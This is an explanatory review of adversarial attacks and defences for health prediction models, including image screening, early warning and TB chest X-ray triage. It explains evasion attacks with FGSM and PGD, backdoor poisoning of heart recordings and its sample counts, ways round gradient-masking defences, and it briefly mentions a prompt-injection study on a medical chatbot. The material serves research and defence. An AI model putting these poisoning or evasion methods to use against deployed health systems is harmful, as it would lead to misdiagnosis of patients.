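# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness, accuracy and response time in AI prediction systems for public health

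## Health prediction systems, attacks on them, and what hardening can cost

A health prediction system is software that takes data about a patient or a population and returns an estimate that somebody acts on, such as an estimate of whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, whether a patient will get worse tonight, or whether dengue cases in a district will rise. Most such systems use machine learning, in which a program fits a model to past examples instead of following rules that experts wrote. An attacker can reverse a model's answer by changing an image in a way no radiologist would notice, putting a false entry in a record, or tampering with a few hundred training examples.

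Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct under such manipulation, and hardening is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make manipulation harder. Hardening usually has drawbacks. The hardened system may make more mistakes on unmanipulated inputs or answer more slowly, and both problems affect patients, nearly all of whom have manipulated nothing. How much accuracy or speed is worth giving up depends on what the system predicts, who could gain by misleading it, and how quickly the prediction is needed.

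### Four kinds of system and their deadlines

In image screening, a model reads a retinal photograph, a chest X-ray or a blood smear and returns a probability of disease. The computation takes milliseconds on a good graphics processor and perhaps seconds on a phone, but the result is usually needed only by the end of the patient's visit. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), the US Food and Drug Administration let a company market a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease in April 2018, the first image-reading system to diagnose without a clinician's input.

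Early-warning systems monitor heart rate, oxygen level and other vital signs, and raise an alarm when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Readings arrive continuously, so each calculation has to finish before the next batch comes in, and an alarm a few minutes late may be useless.

Outbreak surveillance is far slower. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine case reports with weather, travel and online news to spot an outbreak early or forecast its course. The case reports pass through diagnosis, laboratory confirmation and several levels of administration, in some places still on paper. When the data are already days or weeks old, an extra second of computing makes no difference, but spending a few more days checking suspicious reports might.

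Text-based decision support covers language models that summarise records, assign diagnosis codes or answer clinicians' questions. A doctor will wait a few seconds for an answer, but diagnosis codes for billing can be assigned as late as that evening.

Response time here means the time from an input's arrival to a usable prediction, including any screening, repeat measurement and human review. Latency is only the computing part of that time. For example, a defence that adds five milliseconds of latency but sends one scan in twenty to a human reader may add hours to the response time of those scans.

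Researchers have studied these systems very unevenly. In *SoK*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 articles on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. They found that 41.1% of the studies concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% concerned the prediction of disease risk. They found only one attack study on an epidemiological model, in which the attackers altered viral genome sequences so that a program assigned SARS-CoV-2 samples to the wrong lineage.

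### Evasion, poisoning and strategic misreporting

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time to cause a wrong prediction. Finlayson and colleagues discuss financial motives at most length, using hypothetical examples. If an insurer pays for skin surgery only when a model confirms the diagnosis, a dishonest dermatologist could add faint noise to borderline photographs so that the model always confirms it. An insurer could perturb mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it must cover. A company running a drug trial could slightly alter the scans used to measure tumour size. A reviewer would have little basis for challenging the results in borderline cases, since experts already disagree about them.

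A poisoning attack changes training data to cause wrong predictions later. In the most discussed form, the backdoor, the attacker adds examples that pair a marker with a false label, and the finished model behaves normally until it receives an input with that marker. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples often suffice, whatever the size of the training set. They attribute this to repetition, since training typically passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples influence the model 750 to 1,250 times, even if they make up 0.025% of a million images. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators could all insert that many during their normal work.

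The experiments by Chang and colleagues partly fit this picture. They added a short artificial wave to heart recordings and labelled those recordings as atrial fibrillation. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the wave triggered the false diagnosis in 97.67% of cases, while accuracy on unmarked recordings fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% poisoned, the backdoor failed completely. The whole dataset holds 8,528 recordings, so these shares are at most about 430 and 85 recordings, which fall on either side of the lower limit that Abtahi and colleagues give. Results from one dataset are not enough to tell whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned recordings or their share. A cruder attack worked much less well. When Chang and colleagues flipped a random 10% of the labels in intensive-care data, five of six types of model lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy or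 less.

Strategic misreporting, in which people report false information for their own benefit, requires no technical skill. Someone might falsely claim to be vaccinated in order to travel or keep a job. Chang and colleagues mention patients who might hide a stigmatised condition, or exaggerate symptoms to move up a surgery waiting list. The line between honest reporting and an attack is not always clear. Hospitals that look for the best-paying combination of billing codes may enter only codes that are individually true, and Finlayson and colleagues call even this arguably an attack on the payment algorithm. False reports can also poison a model if a developer later trains it on them. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a few hundred recruits visiting clinics with scripted histories until the records contain enough false data to poison a model trained on them, though they have low confidence in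 this scenario.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's design and weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. A transfer attack gets around this limited access by training a substitute model, building the manipulated input against it, and relying on the real model to make the same mistake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), distinguishes these attacks.

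Most published tests are white-box. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that this is a worst case that real attackers often cannot reach. In the scheme of Chang and colleagues, patients usually have no access to the model, clinicians can query it, and only the firm that hosts it is likely to have the weights. White-box results are therefore more useful to a hospital for judging the risk from a corrupt supplier than the risk from a dishonest patient.

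### The perturbation budget and two standard attacks

Researchers assume a limit on how much an attacker can change each input value, because without one the attacker could swap one patient's scan for another's. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image.

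The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the unmodified input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Each change is tiny, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, and their effects on the loss add up.

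Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the procedure in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within ε of its original value. PGD recalculates the direction at each step because the best direction changes along the way. Twenty steps take roughly twenty times as much computing as one, which is a small burden for the attacker but a much larger one for a developer who has to run the attack throughout training.

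Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers they had built from public images. They used PGD, with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, and an adversarial patch, which is a visible sticker-like pattern that works on any image without pixel-by-pixel tailoring. The figures are accuracies.

| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
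| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

Guessing between two possible answers would score well above zero, so the white-box attacks must have reversed the models' answers. The models' average confidence under white-box PGD was 100%, so a low-confidence warning would not have caught these attacks. The transfer figures come from substitute models with the same architecture as their targets. This assumption is generous to the attacker, though Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical developers mostly adapt the same few public networks, so an attacker could make a good guess.

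Later results on other models are similar. Chang and colleagues attacked BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text, with a budget of 8/255. Of 100 images it had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 5 correctly afterwards. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from 2026, cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI at a budget of 0.004, about one grey level.

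### Why stopping FGSM proves little

FGSM depends entirely on the gradient at the unmodified input. A defence can make that gradient misleading without making the model any more robust, an effect called gradient masking. For example, training against FGSM alone can produce a model whose loss has a small kink around each unmodified image, so the first step goes in the wrong direction. PGD recalculates the gradient after leaving the kink and finds a damaging input within the same budget.

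Some defences mask the gradient from PGD as well. Suppose a hospital rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels before the model reads it. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and both formulas return the original image. But the attacker can compute the gradient as though there were no rounding. The eight levels are 32 grey values apart, so changing every pixel by 8 values moves about a quarter of them to the next level, and each of those changes by 32. The total change in the model's input is about the same as it would be without rounding.

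This mistake is not rare. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner quickly broke a series of promising defences that relied on obscured gradients. If a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box test has failed to find damaging inputs that exist, because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. A serious test uses a defence-aware attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

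### Accuracy and the cases it can hide

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unmanipulated inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct predictions when each input is attacked within a stated limit. A robust accuracy figure holds only for the attacks tried, unless there is a proof that it holds for every attack within that limit.

Neither figure distinguishes missed cases of disease from false alarms, but medicine has other measures that do. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

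Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, give an example with 100 test cases, 10 of them diseased:

| | Model: healthy | Model: diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Actually healthy (90) | 80 | 10 |
| Actually diseased (10) | 5 | 5 |

The model has an accuracy of 85% and a specificity of 89%, but its sensitivity is 50% and its precision 33%, so it misses half the cases and two in three of its alarms are false. Labelling everyone healthy would give an accuracy of 90%. If hardening changed the model so that it found 3 of the 10 cases instead of 5, and wrongly flagged 8 healthy people instead of 10, accuracy would still be 85%, but two more patients would go undiagnosed.

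Something similar happened in experiments by Finlayson and colleagues. As a control, they pasted a patch of ordinary X-ray, with no adversarial design, onto their chest images. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.937 to 0.539. This area is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.539 is close to random guessing. The most likely explanation is that most of the test images were normal and the model kept classifying them as normal.

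### The main defences and where their costs fall

| Defence | How it works | Cost in training | Cost in every prediction | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked inputs as well as, or in place of, clean ones | High: an attack at every training step | None | None as such, but clean accuracy often falls |
| Input cleaning | Filters, compresses or rescales the input first | Little | Small | None as such, but cleaning may erase faint signs of disease |
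| Screening detector | Flags suspicious inputs before the prediction model uses them | Moderate: a second component to build | Small to moderate | High: honest inputs wait for a repeat or a human |
| Several models voting | Combines the answers of differently built models | One training run per model | One computation per model | Some, if disagreement triggers a review |
| Repeated noisy predictions | Adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority answer | Some: the model has to cope with noise | High: many computations per answer | Some, if the system abstains without a clear majority |

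Randomised smoothing, which repeats a prediction with added noise, can also provide a provable guarantee. Adversarial training is the usual benchmark, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that it rarely restores accuracy under attack to the original level and often lowers overall accuracy.

*LatAtk*, a paper on a newer attack, reports that Ma and colleagues had found it takes smaller changes to fool a model with medical images than with everyday photographs, but that the attacked medical images are easy to detect because much of the change lies outside the diseased area. This makes screening detectors look especially attractive for medical images. The newer attack concentrates on the diseased area, however, so a detector that works against older attacks may not work against it. Attacks are also rare, so even a good detector can raise many false alarms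 for each real one. If a clinic takes 500 images a day and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them, staff will recheck ten unaltered images daily, possibly for years, before they meet a manipulated one.

Voting has less evidence to support it in this setting. Abtahi and colleagues propose looking for poisoning by comparing models from different suppliers and dates. They describe their configurations as unvalidated and do not estimate the computing power required.

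Some hardening methods don't change the model. For example, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices could store a digital fingerprint of each picture at capture, so that an insurer could later tell whether anyone had edited the file. This adds almost no delay and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it would not stop someone who stuck an adversarial patch on the camera lens.

### How little is documented about real attacks

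A brief search of news reports and research indexes for incidents in 2025 and 2026 found no documented deliberate attack on a health prediction model in use. The search did not cover incident databases or regulators' files, so it does not rule out such attacks.

The incidents it did turn up were about privacy, and neither involved an attempt to make a model give a wrong answer. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation found a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into a decision-support tool. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) covers a similar lapse at Weill Cornell Medicine.

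The research literature does not fill the gap. Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents, and that the success rates they collected come from laboratory conditions. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* used simulated settings to test whether planted instructions could corrupt a chatbot's medical advice. Chang and colleagues say that private data and ethical limits keep nearly all such work in controlled experiments.

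There are two possible explanations for the lack of reported attacks. One is that attacks occur but go unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on expert judgement, that a poisoning campaign would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect because its effects resemble ordinary bias or drifting data. The other is that attackers may have easier options. Health fraud is common, and much of it, such as billing for a treatment that never took place, doesn't require attacking a model. Chang and colleagues cite a US case with 193 defendants and $1.6 billion in losses, and they mention no manipulated model in it. Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to have more reason to attack models once insurers let algorithms confirm diagnoses before paying, since a false claim would then have to get past a model.

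## Why a hardened model can be less accurate

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered data, and researchers disagree about whether it has to. Some argue that the loss is unavoidable for certain data, because the patterns that give a model its last few points of accuracy are also the ones an attacker can most easily change. Others blame poor training methods and a shortage of examples, which developers could in principle fix. Both sides rely on mathematical models and on simulated attacks against public image collections, which nearly all contain everyday photographs rather than medical images.

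### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task for which they could prove that the loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

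In a medical image, the strong feature might be a shadow that a radiologist would recognise, and the weak features might be tiny differences in brightness across many pixels.

If η is 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. With d = 900, the average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a model trained for clean accuracy will rely mostly on the weak features.

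If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, they can shift each weak feature that far towards the wrong label, which is little compared with its ordinary variation. The mean of their average is then 0.1 on the wrong side of zero, so a prediction based on that average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. A model that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, as long as the attacker's limit, ε, is below 1.

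A cleverer combination of features cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

Counting outcomes in 1,000 examples explains this limit. With p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong in about 50 unaltered examples, and there it conflicts with the weak features. A model that is 99% accurate can make only 10 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 10 of those 50 conflicts, or one in five. An attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the opposite label, so the same conflict appears in the 950 examples where the strong feature is right. The model cannot distinguish these conflicts from those in unaltered examples, so it again follows the strong feature in at most one in five. This gives at most 190 correct answers, or a robust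 accuracy of 19%. If clean accuracy falls to 96%, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%, and if clean accuracy falls to 95%, the limit rises to 95%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier and any amount of training data, but only for this task. If the strong feature were always right, a model could use it alone without losing accuracy. If the attacker's budget were only ε = 0.05, the average of the 900 weak features would still be right about 93% of the time under attack. The more weak features there are, the smaller the budget an attacker needs. With 50,000 of them, roughly the number of pixels in a 224 by 224 image, an η of about 0.0134 gives the same 99.9% accuracy, and a shift of 0.027 reduces it to about 0.1%.

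Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They tested each hardened model at the same budget they had used to train it.

| Budget | Hardened model, clean accuracy | Hardened model, robust accuracy | Ordinary model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
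| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 92.20%, and hardening against the largest budget lowered it by 12.6 percentage points. Training on half clean and half attacked images at that budget recovered about five of those points but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. These results fit the theorem, but a poor training method could also produce them.

Hardening a model does not always make it less accurate. With very few training examples, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because the attacked images served as extra training data. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew. One study of chest X-rays found almost no loss of accuracy.

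### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that real images don't behave like the invented task. In four public image sets, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference at any single pixel, so it is on the same scale as the perturbation budget.

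| Image set | Budget usually tested | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They first had to set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

These distances matter because a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are far enough apart. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For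 CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on how far an attacker can move an image.

The proof doesn't contradict the theorem about strong and weak features. As Yang and colleagues point out, the classes in the theorem's task overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. The disagreement is about which assumption fits real images. Their measurements are weaker evidence on this than they seem, because two images count as far apart if even one pixel differs enough, and among thousands of pixels one almost always does.

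The invented task would also pass this test. Among 50,000 examples with 900 weak features each, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by about 3 in at least one feature, roughly 15 times the attacker's limit of 0.2. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier for that task can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. A gap between the classes in a finite collection therefore doesn't prove that an accurate and robust model exists for new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collections, not the underlying distributions, though they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets. Their classifier also requires the location of every possible image of each class, which no training set can provide.

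The separation argument may apply less well to medical images, which Yang and colleagues did not test, than to photographs of cats and lorries. Experts disagree about borderline scans, so two very similar scans can carry different labels.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing. An adversarially trained model reached 99.84% clean accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% on new ones. Its robust accuracy was 43.51% on new images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. The model had largely memorised its training set, a fault called overfitting. The researchers then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%.

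The SVHN model could still improve in both clean and robust accuracy, so it had not reached any limit set by the data. At least part of its accuracy loss therefore came from the training method. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points, and clean accuracy was still more than eight points below that of an ordinary model.

### Robust learning needs more examples

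A shortage of data may explain much of this overfitting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a two-class task in which each example is its class's typical pattern plus random noise. They let the noise in each feature grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of features, so in a large image the noise is much stronger than the pattern.

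A classifier can reach a clean error of at most 1% with a single training example. It keeps the example as a template and checks whether a new input resembles it. The noise in the template is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so over many features the two mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the template can prevent this by pushing every feature in the direction that lowers the resemblance. These pushes do more damage when the template is noisier.

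Averaging n examples divides the template's noise by √n. Schmidt and colleagues showed that, unless the budget ε is very small, the number of examples needed to learn robustly this way grows as ε²√d, where d is the number of values in the input. They also proved that no method can learn robustly with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. For an image with 50,000 values, √d is about 224. The formulas contain unspecified constants, so they show how fast the requirement grows but not how many scans a hospital needs to collect.

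More data would eventually fix this problem. Tsipras and colleagues contrast it with their own task, in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains even with unlimited data. A real system could have both problems. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that they can occur together in models that work out a task from examples supplied with the input. These models need more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, and the trade-off persists even with unlimited examples.

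Nearly black-and-white images are an exception. If every feature is either −1 or +1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes a small perturbation completely. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning in that case needs hardly more data than ordinary learning. MNIST digits are close to this case, which helps to explain why early defences looked so good on them. Chest X-rays contain many intermediate greys, so rounding protects them far less.

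### TRADES, a training loss with an adjustable weight

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes, so an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each part:

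L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives for the original input x, and the maximum is over every altered input x′ within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability. The second term compares the model's answer for the original input with its answer for the altered input that changes it most. This term is small when the two answers nearly agree, even if both are wrong. Standard adversarial training has no such term and instead compares the answer for the altered input with the correct label.

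At each training step, TRADES first adds a little random noise to the image, because the two answers are identical at the original image and leave no gradient to follow. It then runs PGD, for ten steps on CIFAR-10, to make the answers differ as much as possible, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

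In TRADES, the weight β sets how heavily the loss penalises unstable answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a line divided into stripes of width ε, whose labels alternate between positive and negative. As β approaches zero, TRADES produces a model that follows the stripes. This model is always right on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker can always reach the next stripe. As β becomes very large, TRADES produces a model that answers "positive" everywhere, which in a clinic would mean giving every patient the same diagnosis. This model's accuracy is 50% whether or not anyone attacks it.

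On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack, changing β had these effects:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points. A sensible β for one kind of image may therefore be a poor choice for another.

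The equation that splits the error does not prove that a trade-off must exist, because it holds for every model, including a perfect one for which both parts are zero. The theory behind the loss also covers only two-class problems in which the maximum is computed exactly, whereas the experiments use ten classes and approximate the maximum with PGD.

TRADES is also evidence that some of the earlier loss in accuracy was avoidable. With a larger network and β = 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training.

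Because the second term doesn't contain the label, developers can also compute it for unlabelled images. This could help in medicine, where labels need an expert's time. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with a method that first uses an ordinary model to label the unlabelled examples. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says that unlabelled data improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but that the trade-off is still hard to handle.

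### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Hardened models are usually compared on RobustBench, a public list of models that have all been tested with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. RobustBench doesn't show how accurate those models would have been without hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 of them. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

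| Image set and budget | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much hardening reduces accuracy, because the best undefended model may be a different network trained on far more data. It includes only the 41 CIFAR-10, 10 CIFAR-100 and 30 ImageNet models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture. For other models he used a related architecture, and at least one of those matches looks wrong, since his baseline for the top CIFAR-100 model equals his figure for CIFAR-10.

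One hardened ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart, but this doesn't show that hardening leaves accuracy intact. The baselines for many ImageNet architectures come from an older training recipe, and a newer recipe would probably have raised the undefended accuracy.

The trade-off is much milder than it was in 2018, when standard adversarial training gave about 87% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47% under attack. The best model now scores 93.6% and 75.28%, against a stronger set of attacks that can change each image by essentially the same amount. The early models were clearly far from any limit set by the data. On ImageNet, the average hardened model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model of the time, and by 2024 this gap was just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such gap is 4.27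 points, achieved by a system that mixes a robust model with a standard one.

The newest model in this comparison dates from 2024, so the standings are older than they appear. Researchers still use the list, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took two of its four main models from RobustBench. Newer defences have not removed the loss of accuracy either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an add-on to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model raised accuracy under attack by 4.99 points but modestly lowered clean accuracy.

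Training on more data, including generated data, has improved robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that robustness kept improving when training went beyond the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images to a million generated ones. But generated images may still depend on a lot of other data. One project the paper describes filtered its million images with a model trained on 940 million. A hospital studying a rare disease may have nothing comparable. Extra data also cannot explain all the progress, since 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used none. Better architectures and training recipes probably account for much of the improvement on ImageNet.

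Computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted a formula to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and used it to match the previous record with 20% less computing. The same formula predicts that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to become as robust as people. This estimate is a long extrapolation, and a better method would change it.

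Fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image in a single step, has improved on at least one medical image set. *SORA* (2026) tested a new fast method on PathMNIST, a collection of small images from tissue slides. At a budget of 8/255, the new method reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 74.86% and 1.90% for an older fast method. An attacker could still reverse more than half of the new method's correct answers.

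## Hardening chest X-ray models during training

Chest X-rays are a good place to test whether hardening reduces accuracy as much in medicine as it does on everyday photographs, because health programmes already use software to read them and large public collections exist. A 2021 study found no significant loss. However, its main test set was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to patients, and the accuracy and robustness it reports may come from different versions of the model. Newer studies of X-ray defences also have weaknesses. All of these studies attacked recorded images, not systems in use.

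### How screening programmes use the software

Tuberculosis killed more than 1.23 million people in 2024, as Carnimeo notes in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*. Many places where it is common have few radiologists. Computer-aided detection software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a threshold take a sputum test for the bacteria. Models that detect pneumonia also score X-rays, and many check for a dozen other conditions at the same time.

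The World Health Organization (WHO) advises that tuberculosis programmes may use computer-aided detection software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a release reposted by the patient organisation EATG. Programmes supported by the Global Fund, a large international funder, use AI-assisted screening in more than 22 countries, according to its head, cited in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026).

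*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a campaign in Manila that screened 14,739 people and found 633 TB cases. With the threshold at 28, the detection software referred 32.6% of people for a sputum test, and 4.9% of everyone screened tested positive. After the team raised the threshold to 32, referrals fell below 25% and positive tests fell to 4.2%. Per 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer sputum tests and 7 fewer cases found. The two periods covered different people, so the new threshold may not explain the whole drop.

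If a hardened model gave slightly different scores, these numbers would change too, and the programme would have to set its threshold again. Adversarial training would not slow the readings, but filters that check or clean each X-ray before the model reads it would.

### Han and colleagues' experiment

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, hardened models for three kinds of scan:

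- CheXpert, a collection from which they used 191,027 chest X-rays for training. The test set had 202 X-rays, with diagnoses agreed by three radiologists.
- Luna16, from which they cut 6,691 small images out of 888 CT scans of the lungs.
- kneeMRI, from which they took 3,081 slices out of 917 MRI scans of injured and healthy knees.

They also tested the X-ray models on 22,433 images from ChestX-ray8, a collection from a different institution that had played no part in training.

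For each kind of scan, they trained three versions of ResNet-50, a common image network: one with ordinary training, one with standard adversarial training, and one with adversarial training that used separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.005, or just over one grey level. The ordinary X-ray model's accuracy dropped drastically under attacks with budgets of up to 0.01, while adversarial training made the drop smaller.

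### Why clean and attacked images need separate normalisation

Batch normalisation layers keep the signals inside a network on a common scale. For each pattern that the network looks for, the layer takes the strength of the response, a, and calculates

output = γ · (a − μ) / σ + b

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a across the current batch of images. After training, the layer uses stored averages of both. The network learns the scale γ and the shift b.

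Mixing clean and attacked images in one such layer can hide faint signs of disease. Suppose that a response averages 2 on clean X-rays and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Suppose also that a response of 3 on a clean X-ray is a faint sign of disease. With γ = 1 and b = 0, the following happens:

1. If the layer sees only clean images, a typical clean X-ray gives an output of 0 and the faint sign gives 1.
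2. If half the batch consists of attacked images, the mean rises to 3. The standard deviation rises to about 1.41, because the gap between the two groups adds to the spread.
3. The typical clean X-ray now gives −0.71 and the faint sign gives 0, so they are closer together.
4. The next step in most networks sets negative values to 0. Both X-rays now give 0, and later layers cannot tell them apart.

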